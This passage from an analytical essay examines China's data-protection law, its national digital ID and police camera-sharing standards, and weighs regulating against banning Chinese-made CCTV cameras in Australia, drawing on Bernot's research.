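Article 62 of the PIPL prepared for a national digital ID by requiring the CAC to support building public services for confirming identity online. The Measures now encourage organisations to use these services.

Companies that use the service can store fewer faces, but more checks then pass through a system under state control. If the service logs which company asked about which person, and when, those logs could show where someone banks, shops and has online accounts. The privacy risk depends on what the service logs, how long it keeps the logs and who can search them. Article 34 of the PIPL would apply to a police search of the logs, but its enforcement has the weaknesses already described.

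The Ministry of Public Security's role in the ID supports the fourth premise more strongly than the minister's signature does. The ministry's police forces use facial recognition, and it also developed the app people use to register for the ID system, which companies are encouraged to rely on.

### Police systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent documents show that the police are getting more information about the country's cameras. The camera regulations gave operators of existing systems 90 days from 1 April 2025 to register them. If operators complied, local police have had a record of the number, type and location of cameras in malls, hospitals and stations since about the end of June 2025.

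The Standardization Administration of China later issued a national standard on sharing the footage, *GB/T 46360-2025* (2025), which sets technical requirements for a network that exchanges public security video and took effect on 1 May 2026. It is a recommended standard, so authorities do not have to adopt it, and its publication does not show that the cameras have been connected. The standard and the regulations are evidence of what the police will be able to do, but only indirect evidence of what they are doing now. Neither gives figures on how often officers run facial recognition searches.

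Bernot doubts that surveillance in China is total, which counts against the strongest form of the argument, that the state can watch anyone it likes at any time. But the obstacles that Bernot and Trevaskes list are practical, not legal, so someone could accept their account of patchy surveillance and still hold that the law does little to restrain the police. And if incompatible systems are part of what protects people now, a working standard for sharing video would reduce that protection.

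### Chinese-made cameras in Australia

Bernot has also looked at similar questions in Australia, which buys the equipment. In 2021 independent researchers counted more than 60,000 networks of Hikvision and Dahua cameras there, over 41,000 of them Hikvision's, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Regulating Chinese-Made CCTV Cameras in Australia*. Authorities have since removed such cameras from federal and state buildings.

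In *Understanding the risks of China-made CCTV surveillance cameras in Australia*, Bernot and Smith (2023) separate three common concerns about the cameras: the manufacturers' links with the Communist Party, the equipment's cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and the companies' sales of cameras in Xinjiang. They favour regulation, including of biometric data, over a blanket ban.

That preference is easier to understand when the risks are separated, because each calls for a different remedy. Security testing can find vulnerabilities in cameras from any country, whereas a ban on two brands leaves the others untested. Links with the Party are a reason to keep certain suppliers out of sensitive buildings, but a weaker reason to remove a camera from a corner shop. Sales in Xinjiang raise an ethical question about whom Australians should buy from, which making the cameras secure would not resolve. Rules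 on biometric data cover Australian operators who run facial recognition on footage from any camera, a practice that a ban on particular brands does not address.

A ban is quick and easy to check, and it does not depend on inspectors finding every flaw. Those advantages may be enough to justify a ban for a defence building. A ban is harder to justify for tens of thousands of ordinary networks, where replacing the cameras would cost a lot and might not change the operators' own practices.

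Bernot took a similar line in a February 2023 opinion piece, which the South China Morning Post republished as *Is Australia's fear over Chinese-made surveillance cameras justified?* In it, Bernot calls for rules for suppliers and a more systematic approach to all critical technologies that collect data. Bernot also reports the concern of Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency, about "where data would end up and what else it could be used for". A ban on Chinese cameras partly addresses where the data ends up, but footage from any camera can be put to other uses if its operator is free to do so.
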